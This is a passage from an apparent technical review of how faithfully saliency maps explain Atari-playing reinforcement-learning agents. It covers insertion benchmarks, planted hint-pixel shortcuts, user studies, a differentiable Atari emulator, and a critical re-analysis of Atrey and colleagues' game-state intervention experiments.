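With a black fill, the best maps beat random ones by a wide margin in every game. SARFA, whose formula targets the choice of action, did best on the advantage in three of the four games, and occlusion did well on the Q-value. This is good evidence that these maps contain information about the network, but which one to use depends on what it is supposed to explain. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA scored only 0.83 on the Q-value, not far above the random map's 0.53. The original blur map did poorly on both measures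 there, with 0.66 and 0.15.

With noise, the results are much worse. On the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beat all the methods. Its margins over the best method are too small to mean much. In Space Invaders the gap is 0.02, but single-frame scores had a standard deviation of about 4, so the average would be uncertain by about 0.13 even with 1,000 independent frames. The methods still failed the test in these two cases, because none of them performed better than random numbers.

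### Why the winner depends on the fill

Occlusion and SARFA both used black patches in this comparison. Huber and colleagues then repeated the test with grey patches for occlusion and blurred ones for SARFA, and left everything else the same. These are the scores for Ms. Pac-Man.

| How the map was made | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
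| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black patches | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred patches | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Changing the occlusion color from black to grey took occlusion from the best method to worse than random under one test, and did the reverse under the other. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, both new versions also beat the random map on the advantage with noise, though only slightly in Space Invaders.

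A network with a single linear output shows why this happens. The effect of revealing a pixel is its weight multiplied by the difference between its true brightness and the fill. Take two pixels in Space Invaders. One belongs to an alien, with a brightness of 1 and a weight of 2. The other is a point in the empty space above the cannon, with a brightness of 0. Its weight is −3, because anything bright there is probably a falling shot. The effects are

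Black fill: alien 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, empty space −3 × (0 − 0) = 0

Grey fill: alien 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, empty space −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5

The alien matters and the empty space does not when the fill is black, but the empty space matters more when the fill is grey, because revealing it removes an apparent shot. Both rankings correctly describe the same network. Random noise between 0 and 1 has an average brightness of 0.5, so in this linear case its average effect equals that of medium grey. This would explain why maps made with grey patches did well when the test used noise. Maps made with blurred patches also did better with noise.

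Since black patches come close to deleting objects in Ms. Pac-Man, Huber and colleagues suggest that SARFA maps made with them can show which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action. They recommend deciding on the question first, then choosing the formula and fill to match.

### Frames that the game would never draw

Several scores in the tables are above 1, which is odd for a test of recovery because the Q-value curve ends at 1. An average of 3.08 means that partly revealed frames often gave much higher Q-values than the real frame. Suppose that a black frame gives a Q-value of 0, and that in a frame of Ms. Pac-Man the pills add 14 and a ghost subtracts 4, so the original Q-value is 10. Covering the ghost raises the Q-value, so occlusion gives the ghost a negative score and ranks it last. During the test the pills appear first and the Q-value rises to 14, or 1.4 times the original,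 then falls to 10 when the ghost appears. With a map that ranks the ghost first, the Q-value initially drops to −4, or −0.4 times the original.

A map scores higher on the insertion test if it ranks threats last, even when a threat is the reason for the move. The blur map squares every change and doesn't distinguish pills from ghosts, so it is at a disadvantage in this test. A few frames can also dominate the average. Huber and colleagues saw Q-values of about 1 in some Ms. Pac-Man frames and about 50 in others, and the same excess is much larger when divided by 1 than by 50.

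A more general problem is that nobody knows how a network should respond to a maze half covered in noise, because it was never trained on such images. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a fully hidden frame a higher value than the original. This made one way of scaling the results unreliable, because it set the hidden frame to 0 and the original to 1. Whenever the hidden frame had the higher value, the curve was inverted, and the standard deviation of the scaled advantage across frames reached 165.20 with some settings. They used the raw advantage instead, which had a standard deviation of at most 1.42 in the same trials.

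A low insertion score may thus arise because the map ranks the pixels badly or because the network responds erratically to partly hidden frames. The random baseline helps only partly, because different maps produce different kinds of partial frame. A random map reveals pixels scattered over the whole screen, so every object is half visible halfway through the test, while a sharply focused map reveals a few objects completely and leaves large areas of noise. The network may work better with the scattered pixels, which could be one reason random maps did so well with noise.

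This problem affects perturbation maps as well as the tests of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists perturbed inputs outside the range of real data as a cause of implausible explanations, and includes occlusion and SHAP among its examples. A perturbation map and an insertion test that use the same fill may agree because both pick up the same erratic response. Huber and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who found that such tests are sensitive to details such as the fill and advised running several versions. Agreement between the results with a black fill and with noise would be more convincing than a high score on either, but no method in the benchmark achieved it throughout.

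### Other evidence from recent work

There seems to be no newer fidelity benchmark of comparable breadth for game-playing agents, and some recent metrics with similar names measure something else. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how well the salient areas of agents in simulated control tasks match the task-relevant parts of the image when the background is disturbed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its own agent scored 0.908, and two earlier designs scored 0.862 and 0.833. These scores compare agents on the assumption that the maps are accurate, so, like agreement with human gaze, they don't measure fidelity.

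*Attention Trajectories* checks its main Atari comparisons by repeating them with plain gradients, with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, and with a perturbation method. All three methods confirmed that DQN agents come to give the bricks in Breakout much more weight than A2C and PPO agents do, so the finding is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the α1β0 rule. This agreement is weaker evidence about any single map, because different methods can share a bias towards large or sharp-edged objects. That bias affects the comparison between agents less, since all the agents were shown the same frames.

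## Trying maps on agents whose cue is known

Checking whether a saliency map is right requires knowing what the agent relies on. One way to arrange this is to add a cue to the game that reveals good moves, train an agent with it, and see whether the map highlights the cue. Greydanus and colleagues did this in three Atari games, and their result is the strongest evidence so far that saliency maps can expose an agent's use of a shortcut.

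### The hint-pixel experiment

For each game, they took a strong agent as the expert and trained new agents to copy it.

1. For each frame, find the action that the expert considers most probable.
2. Write this action into the top of the frame as a row of "hint pixels", with one position per action and only the expert's choice lit up. In a game with four actions, the hint for the third would be dark, dark, bright, dark.
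3. Train a network to predict the expert's choices from these frames. It learns from the expert's example instead of from reward.
4. Train a control agent in the same way, but fill its hint pixels with random values, so that only the game itself can help it.
5. Stop after 3 million frames.

By then, all the agents in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout scored at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues call the agents with useful hints overfitted, because they can copy the expert without looking at the game. Watching the agents play did not reveal which ones were overfitted, but the blur maps differed clearly between the two kinds in all three games. The overfitted agents' maps were bright on the hint pixels, though in some Breakout frames the ball was bright too.

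The control agents make this a fair test because their frames also contained hint pixels. A method that just highlights small bright spots would have highlighted the hints for both kinds of agent.

However, Greydanus and colleagues compared the maps by eye and report no measurement over many frames. They also don't report changing the hints while an overfitted agent played. Lighting up the wrong position would have tested directly whether the agent relied on the hint, because an agent that did should then have chosen the wrong action. Without that test, the "known" answer, that the agent relied on the hints, is an inference from how they trained it.

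The hint pixels were also easy for a blur map to detect. They were small, so blurring nearly deleted them, and they were at the edge of the screen, away from the ball and paddles. Each frame had a new hint, so the agent's memory of earlier frames could not fully replace it. An agent's use of empty background would have been much harder to detect, because a blur map always leaves those areas dark.

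### Showing the maps to students

Greydanus and colleagues then surveyed 31 non-expert students. The students watched clips of an overfitted agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each viewing, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Can't tell | Overfitted agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% (5 students) | 48.4% (15) | 35.5% (11) |
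| Video with maps | 16.1% (5) | 25.8% (8) | 58.1% (18) |

Participants also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. When judging the overfitted agent without maps, 67.7 per cent named the ball; with maps, the same share named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9 to 32.3 per cent with maps, probably because its map also highlighted the paddle and the bricks.

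The maps evidently helped, but 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the control agent. Those 13 included at least three of the 21 who had spotted the hint pixels, so seeing the shortcut did not always lead students to judge the agent less robust.

Every student saw the maps on the second viewing, so watching the clips again could explain some of the change. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because students generally wrote that they had changed their minds after seeing the overfitted agent attend to "the green dots".

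The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers knew what to look for. Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves. The students may not have known about the hints, but they had two agents to compare and a question that implied one was worse. Someone checking a new agent usually has only that agent and no idea what might be wrong with it.

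### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder situation with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified dog breeds. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one class.

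They then checked that the networks had learned to use the cue. They took images that a network did not assign to the chosen class, added the cue, and counted how often the network switched to that class. They considered a network to rely on the cue if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and to be normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class. The hint-pixel experiment did not include this kind of check.

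Each saliency map was then compared with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The scores below, for plain gradients and guided backpropagation, use the structural similarity index, on which Adebayo and colleagues count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Task and method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, normal network | Blurred background, network relies on it |
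|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Bone age, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Dog breed, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Dog breed, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the tag slightly better than those of networks that relied on it. A bright tag was therefore weak evidence that the network was using it. The blurred background hardly showed up in the maps.

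False alarms may be less common with game-playing agents. The normal classifiers had apparently never seen a hospital tag in training, so they had no chance to learn to ignore it. The control agents in the hint-pixel experiment saw useless hints in every frame, so they could learn to ignore them. An Atari agent likewise sees the same score display throughout training, but a new object pasted into its frames could cause a false alarm.

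A map also cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the image. To imitate a user who does not suspect the tag, Adebayo and colleagues took images without it and compared the maps of networks that relied on the tag with those of normal networks. They reasoned that similar maps would not alert the user. Similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 for plain gradients, which is weak to borderline on their scale. The gradient maps did differ, but the difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ. A user with only one network also has no second map for comparison.

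Their study of 200 people is easier to interpret. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some were warned that a network might rely on an irrelevant cue. For the defective classifier, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with saliency maps, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps made people less confident in the defective classifier, but not enough to reject it. The only group that gave it a median rating of 2 had been warned and saw the results of a method that measures how strongly the output responds to a concept named in advance.

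*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some types may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Both conclusions could be right if the maps contain traces of a cue but people do not notice them.

If researchers already suspect that a model relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing maps for inputs that contain the cue and for the output it is supposed to favour. In Atari, that means choosing frames where the cue is present and mapping the action it predicts, rather than browsing frames for anything unusual.

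### A shortcut that a map did reveal

A saliency map can also point to a shortcut that nobody planted. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, a non-Atari running and jumping game, and rewarded them for progress to the right. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method highlighted the score and timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures.

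The timer and the background can both predict progress. If a level always unfolds in the same way, the timer indicates roughly how far the character has got, so an agent can memorise which moves to make at which time. The background also indicates progress because it scrolls backwards as the character runs forwards. Neither helps much on a level with a different layout.

To follow up on the map, Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward. They also trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out and tested them on 11 new levels. Average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs.

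This is good evidence that the scoreboard can be a shortcut and that removing it helps. But both experiments trained new agents, so they do not show how much the original agent relied on the scoreboard. Changing the timer while that agent played would have tested this. The roughly 10 per cent improvement suggests that the scoreboard was a fairly small part of the problem.

Greydanus and colleagues reported similar-looking faults in weak agents but did not follow them up. In Enduro, for example, the map was bright on the distant mountains and dark on a nearby car, and they presumed the agent was using the mountains to navigate. This is only a hypothesis without an experiment like those on Sonic.

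Song and colleagues call the general problem observational overfitting, meaning that an agent learns to use features of the picture that are irrelevant to how the game works. They write the picture of level θ in game state s as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where f produces the features that mean the same in every level, g_θ produces the decoration, which differs between levels, and h combines the two. An agent with policy π does not rely on the decoration if

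∇_θ π(φ_θ(s)) = 0 for every s

which means that its behaviour stays the same when only the decoration changes.

They built artificial tasks on this principle, in which one half of an 84 × 84 image came from f and the other half from g_θ. In one test, networks received only the decoration. A network of the type used for DQN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, while a larger and deeper network could not memorise even two. Song and colleagues used the tasks to compare network designs, but the tasks would also be suitable for testing saliency methods. If an agent ignores the decoration, its map should be dark on that half of the image, and an experimenter could check that the agent ignores it by changing θ.

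### Do maps help people understand agents?

Experiments on people's understanding of agents have had mixed results. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people with no background in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, built for the study, in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map each turn. They predicted its target before each of 14 decisions, and at the end they described how it chose.

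One group saw only the game and the score, and a second also saw saliency maps. A third saw "reward bars", which split each Q-value into the types of reward the agent expected, such as damage to enemies or to friends. The fourth saw both kinds of explanation. The maps came from changing an object's properties, for example turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30 per cent, and not from blurring.

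People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars improved descriptions on average (p = 0.012), but the effect of maps was marginal (p = 0.086). Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen maps. All eight who noticed that it wrongly expected penalties for harming its own side had seen reward bars.

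The predictions varied too much between situations to favour one explanation. On one decision where the agent's own health was important, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed the maps. On three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people had apparently tried to consider everything they had seen. The introduction may also have misled participants by describing saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", although a network has no gaze.

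Maps had a small effect in Pac-Man too. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, added maps from layer-wise relevance propagation to short videos summarising an agent's play. Choosing important scenes instead of random ones clearly improved people's understanding. Adding maps made no significant difference in most comparisons, although there was some evidence that they helped people recognise what information an agent used. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) ran user studies that combined such summaries with reward bars instead of maps.

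Iyer and colleagues asked people to judge whether an object map belonged to the Pac-Man clip they had just watched, and to explain and predict moves. Accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second, so people can learn to read such maps. But a map doesn't have to accurately show what the agent attends to for people to match it to a clip. A drawing that marked every ghost and pill would also be easy to match.

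Studies of this kind also need a correct answer to score participants against, and researchers often have to supply it themselves. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which tested explanations made of altered game images, participants chose the objects they thought were important to each of three Pac-Man agents. They got the point for each agent whether or not they selected Pac-Man, because the researchers considered Pac-Man the main source of information for all three. That is plausible, but some of Greydanus and colleagues' half-trained agents seemed to track empty corridors instead.

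When participants compared the agents, the same study used measured results as the correct answer, but which agent was better depended on the measure. The agent with the lowest average score, 944 points, survived for about 6,490 steps, while the one with the highest, 2,036 points, survived for 708.

### An Atari console with known causes

Maier and colleagues propose another way to get a known answer: explain the console instead of an agent. The Atari 2600 has a simple processor, a program on a cartridge, 128 bytes of memory and a graphics chip that draws the picture line by line. An expert can trace the cause of every pixel through these parts. The console is also complicated enough that an explanation of it can be wrong.

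They were inspired by an earlier study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a closely related processor. The methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor was organised.

Maier and colleagues wrote two new software versions of the console and compared them with Xitari, the emulator DeepMind released with DQN. They ran 64 games with a fixed series of joystick actions. In every frame of every game, all 128 bytes of memory and all the pixels matched Xitari's.

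Both versions are differentiable, which means that a program can compute gradients through them. An ordinary emulator has no useful gradients because it works in discrete steps. When the processor decides whether to jump to another part of its program, a tiny change in the input normally changes nothing, so the derivative is zero. The new versions keep the exact result of each step but borrow a derivative from a smooth substitute:

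output = soft + constant(hard − soft)

Here "hard" is the exact result and "soft" is the smooth one. The two soft terms cancel, so the output equals the hard result. When computing gradients, the program treats the expression in brackets as a constant, which leaves only the derivative of the soft result.

These gradients are therefore surrogates. Suppose the processor jumps ahead by 10 positions if a flag z is 1 and stays put if it is −1. The smooth version multiplies the jump by 1 / (1 + e^(−αz)), where α sets how sharp the switch is. At z = 1, the surrogate gradient is about 2.1 if α is 2 and about 0.15 if α is 6. The real console jumps by 10 in both cases, so the size of the gradient depends on a setting that the console doesn't have.

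Maier and colleagues' main demonstration uses Space Invaders, where the joystick moves the cannon. The gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number. A saliency map made from this gradient would suggest that the joystick has no effect. They then added a smooth rule for drawing the cannon between pixel positions, and the entire gradient for "right" fell on the cannon's edges. They also used the method in reverse to find which joystick direction moves the cannon to the right. It gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

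The gradients gave the correct answer only after the researchers added the smooth rule where they knew the signal was getting lost. Knowing the answer in advance had also helped with the hint pixels.

Maier and colleagues describe their work as a foundation with a qualitative study of gradients. They leave ranking saliency methods and studying a trained agent to future research. The console can show which bytes of memory produced the pixels under a bright patch on an agent's map, but not whether the agent's network used those pixels.

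## Changing the game state to test what a map suggests

Atrey and colleagues drew three testable claims from patterns in their own agents' saliency maps, then changed the game to test each one. In Breakout, they moved a tunnel in the brick wall, and the brightness on the map did not move with it. In Amidar, they falsified the displayed score, and the agent played worse while the score stayed about as bright on the map. They also moved Amidar's enemies nearer to the player and farther away, which had almost no effect on the enemies' brightness. They concluded that saliency maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between things on the screen and the agent's behaviour.

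The paper gives good reason not to infer an agent's strategy from a heatmap. It is less clear that the maps were wrong, because each of the three results could have occurred even with an accurate map. Some numbers in the paper's tables also contradict its text.

The agents were standard A2C networks trained for 40 million iterations. Atrey and colleagues computed gradient, blur and object maps from the same edited game states, and measured an object's saliency as the average brightness in a box around it. They call their choice of network arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a method rather than explain a particular agent.

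### Games with an editable state

Most researchers run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which executes the original cartridges. ALE gives access to the console's 128 bytes of memory, but the bytes are unlabeled, so anyone who wants to move a brick must first work out which ones store the bricks. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by rewriting the games from scratch. Its version of Breakout looks nearly identical to the original, but a program can pause the game at any frame, export its state, change that state and resume play.

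*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version with three games: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. The experimenter edits the game state as text, which might specify an enemy's starting position, direction and movement rule. On a laptop, ToyBox ran Breakout at about 230,000 frames per second, compared with 52,000 for ALE.

The copies are not exact, because the original source code is unavailable. For example, the real console draws only some of Amidar's enemies in each frame to save computation, while ToyBox draws them all. Tosch and colleagues therefore checked whether agents performed similarly in both versions. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms and had every agent play 30 games. Scores and rankings were roughly comparable in Breakout and Amidar. They could not compare scores in Space Invaders, because ToyBox has only the first level. Strictly,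 results from ToyBox apply only to agents playing its versions of the games, but the results for Breakout and Amidar probably also apply to the originals.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The claim about Breakout was that the agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and to aim the ball at it. Atrey and colleagues began with a frame in which the blur map was bright at a gap in the bricks. They then made several edits:

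- They shifted the bricks to the left or right by various distances.
- They mirrored the bricks and left the ball and paddle in place.
- They moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well as shifting the bricks.
- They mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

The tunnel was fainter on the map when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks left and brighter when they moved them right. The tunnel's distance from the paddle, which was on the right, might have explained this, but the original pattern did not return when they moved or mirrored the paddle and ball too. They concluded that the brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, and not simply on the presence of a tunnel or its position relative to the ball.

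Mirroring everything is the cleanest of these edits, because a mirrored wall could occur in normal play. A shifted wall may be unlike any the agent has seen, since a wall that spans the screen cannot slide sideways without leaving a gap at one edge or wrapping around to the other. Mirroring also swaps the roles of left and right, but this swap should not affect a blur map, whose score adds up the changes in all the logits. An agent that treated both sides alike would therefore have a mirrored map. The test requires mirroring all four frames that the network receives, because otherwise the ball appears to jump across the screen.

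Unlike the two Amidar cases, this one has no table of results. The evidence is pictures of a few edited boards, so it does not show how often the brightness fails to follow a tunnel or how much it changes on average.

### What the mismatch can mean

The test assumes, as Atrey and colleagues state, that learned policies "should be semantically invariant under manipulations of the RL environment". An agent that aims at tunnels should therefore do so wherever they appear. If the agent aims only at tunnels on the right, an accurate map should stop highlighting the tunnel when it moves to the left. A map that fails to highlight the moved tunnel may therefore be unfaithful, or it may correctly show that the agent's policy is tied to one part of the screen.

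To tell these apart, the experimenter also has to measure what the agent does.

| | Brightness follows the tunnel | Brightness does not follow the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Agent aims at the moved tunnel | The claim survives | The map misses something the agent relies on |
| Agent does not aim at the moved tunnel | The tunnel affects the network's output but not the agent's aim | The claim is false, and the map may be accurate |

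Atrey and colleagues measured brightness, so their result belongs in the right-hand column, but they did not count where the agent sent the ball, so it could be either entry in that column. Both entries count against inferring from the first heatmap that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but only the upper one counts against the saliency method.

The way these networks are built makes a policy tied to one part of the screen quite likely. The convolutional layers respond to a tunnel in much the same way on the left as on the right, but the next layer has separate weights for each part of the screen, so what the network learns about a tunnel in one place does not automatically apply to a tunnel in another. An agent that keeps opening its tunnels on the right will see few examples elsewhere, and its training score will not reflect this gap.

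Foley and colleagues found behaviour of this kind in two agents trained with PPO, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. For each brick on the board, they removed the rest of its column, so a single hit would complete a tunnel. They measured how many steps the agent took to hit the remaining brick, with 30 trials per brick and one life per trial. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have hit the remaining brick quickly wherever the column was.

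The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side, and the one with more training to the centre column. Both hit predictable places however the bricks were arranged. Foley and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels. The agents could usually return balls launched at angles that did not occur in training, so they were not simply replaying a fixed series of moves.

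The agent with more training averaged 777 points in ordinary play, where clearing one level is worth 432, so it could play well without a general ability to aim at tunnels. A baseline would make the test stronger, since some bricks may be easier to hit than others for any player. For bricks in the bottom row, the experimenter could compare how long the agent takes to complete the tunnel with how long it takes to hit the same brick in a full wall. If the times were equal, the tunnel would make no difference to the agent's aim.

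These results make it more plausible that the map is accurate in the Breakout case, but they do not settle the question because Atrey and colleagues used a different agent, trained with A2C. There is also some reason to doubt the map, because Huber and colleagues found that the blur map hardly depends on the network's output layer. A change in the map's brightness therefore need not correspond to a change in which action the agent prefers. One could repeat the mirror test with a method that scores only the chosen action, and let the agent play on from each board.

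### Falsifying the score in Amidar

Amidar's displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure. This is surprising because the score has no effect on the enemies or the grid. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with more reward. Or, since Amidar always runs the same way, the agent might use the score to look up its next move in a memorised route. They combined these explanations into the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide to the board, and so follows similar paths in different games.

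They tested this by changing the score in four ways while the agent played:

- Reset: set the score to 0 at intervals of 5 to 20 steps.
- Random: set it to a random number from 1 to 200 at intervals of 5 to 20 steps.
- Fixed: choose a number from 0 to 200 and keep it for the whole game.
- Countdown: start at 3,000 and subtract between 1 and 20 at every step.

For each change, they tracked the reward and the saliency of the score for 1,000 steps, averaging both over 50 samples. An experimenter who edits the score needs to separately count the points earned to measure the reward.

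All four changes to the score display affected the agent's reward, by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. The agent therefore relied on the display, as the saliency maps had suggested.

The saliency maps did not show how much the score mattered to the agent. According to Atrey and colleagues, the score's brightness followed nearly the same course as before under all four changes, although some changes harmed the agent's play more than others. They describe the agent's behaviour as "underdetermined" by saliency, meaning that the same brightness is compatible with very different results.

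This is true, but an accurate map should show the same thing if the agent reads the score in every frame. Suppose an agent always moves its paddle to the height of the ball. Moving the ball changes the agent's action, but the agent relies on the ball just as much as before, so the ball should stay equally bright on the map. Likewise, a false score can lead the agent into an enemy even though the network depends on the score as much as it did before. A saliency map estimates the effect of hiding the score in one frame, not what will happen if the score shows another number for the next thousand frames.

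The experiment also provides only limited support for the claim about a memorised route. If each score triggered the next move, a fixed score would trigger the same move repeatedly and should harm performance about as much as random numbers. But only the resets and random numbers are described in the text as degrading performance. The countdown is hard to interpret because, at 10 points per step, it would reach zero after 300 of the 1,000 steps. It would last to the end only if it fell by an average of 3 points per step or less.

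A more direct test would be to pause the game and replace the displayed score with one from another point on the agent's usual route. If the agent then made the move it usually makes at that score, it would be using the score to look up its moves. If it only played badly, the unusual combination of score and board might have disrupted the network's output without the score determining which move the agent made.

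### Correlations that do not match the text

Atrey and colleagues also tested whether saliency and reward changed together. At each step, they took the differences in reward and in saliency between the altered game and the original, then correlated the two. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The results below include a value for the gradient map from the web version of the paper. A dagger marks correlations with a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong less than 5 per cent of the time.

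| Change to the score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.274† | −0.10† | 0.149† |
| Random | 0.142† | −0.02 | 0.281† |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286† |
| Countdown | 0.119† | −0.09† | 0.261† |

In the table, the object-map correlations are significant for three of the four changes and insignificant only for the fixed score, but the text describes them as insignificant for all but one change. Across all three maps, nine of the twelve correlations in the table are significant.

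The text correctly describes the correlations as weak. Even the strongest, 0.286, accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. The small p-values are also weaker evidence than they look. They are consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent observations, but consecutive steps are far from independent. The reward at step 501 is usually the same as at step 500, and the score display has barely changed. If the 1,000 steps were equivalent to only 50 independent observations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and only two of the twelve would pass.

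When an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward to the end and set the saliency to zero. This is a further problem because it can create a correlation even if the map never changes while the agent is alive.

Suppose every living agent earns 0.1 points per step and the brightness of the score is always 10. All the original games last 1,000 steps. With the false score, half the games end at step 400 and another 30 per cent at step 800.

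| Step | False-score games still running | Average reward, original and false score | Difference in reward | Average saliency, original and false score | Difference in saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 20 and 20 | 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| 600 | 50% | 60 and 50 | −10 | 10 and 5 | −5 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 100 and 64 | −36 | 10 and 2 | −8 |

The false score had no effect on the map of any living agent. The two differences still have a correlation of 0.92 at these three steps because deaths lower both averages at once.

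This rule could account for some or all of the positive correlations for the object and gradient maps. It would also tend to produce higher correlations for changes that killed more agents, which may be why the resets and random numbers have the highest values for the object map. The negative correlations for the blur map need another explanation, because zeros after death make the correlation more positive.

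The size of the effect depends on when the games ended. If many games with a false score had ended early, the added zeros should have pulled their average saliency well below the original. Puzzlingly, the paper describes the saliency as following the original very closely. This close match is possible if the original games ended at similar times or if a few early deaths caused most of the loss in reward.

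The simplest remedy is to compare only steps at which both the original and the altered game are still running. It would be better to pause the original game at many points, draw each frame with several different scores, and compare the resulting maps and action probabilities. Each comparison would then involve the same board, and the agent would still be alive.

### Moving the enemies

In the last case, Amidar's enemies seemed to become brighter in the saliency maps as they approached the player. This led to the claim that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids colliding with them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. They then moved enemies that were salient at the time nearer to the player or farther away, and recalculated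 the correlation.

A negative correlation means that nearer enemies are brighter. The dagger again marks p-values below 0.05.

| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved | Gradient map, ordinary play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204† | −0.126† | −0.055 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191† | 0.132 | −0.145† |
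| 3 | 0.119† | −0.022 | −0.283† | −0.008 | −0.113† |
| 4 | −0.275† | −0.028 | −0.320† | 0.003 | −0.087† |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217† | 0.032 | −0.076† |

The text reports that there is clearly no correlation in ordinary play, and that the blur and gradient maps agree. This is roughly right for the object map, although enemy 4 is an exception and enemy 3 was slightly brighter when it was farther away. The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint. With 1,000 frames, its p-value would be far below 0.001, but the table gives 0.35. A correlation of −0.0298 would match the reported p-value, so a zero seems to be missing.

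The text is wrong about the blur map, where all five enemies were brighter when they were nearer. The correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.191 to −0.320, with p-values below 10⁻⁸. The gradient map shows a weaker version of the same pattern for four of the five enemies.

Correlations this small could still matter, because even a simple rule can produce a modest correlation. Suppose that an agent responds to an enemy only within 10 pixels, that enemies are equally common at all distances from 0 to 150 pixels, and that a perfect map scores an enemy 1 inside this range and 0 outside. The correlation between score and distance is only −0.43, because a straight line fits a sudden step badly. Some noise in the map could easily weaken it to −0.3 or −0.2. Comparing average brightness inside and outside a danger zone would be easier to interpret than a correlation over all distances.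 Distance along the grid would also measure danger better, since an enemy a few pixels away may have no short route to the player.

When the researchers moved the enemies, the blur-map correlation disappeared for four of the five. Something else in ordinary play, such as where on the grid the player tends to meet enemies, had presumably made nearby ones brighter. This result makes a better case for intervening than the one in the text, where Atrey and colleagues argue that a lack of correlation in ordinary play can rule out most causal claims without intervention. With the blur map, ordinary play alone gave strong statistical support for the claim, and only moving the enemies exposed the problem.

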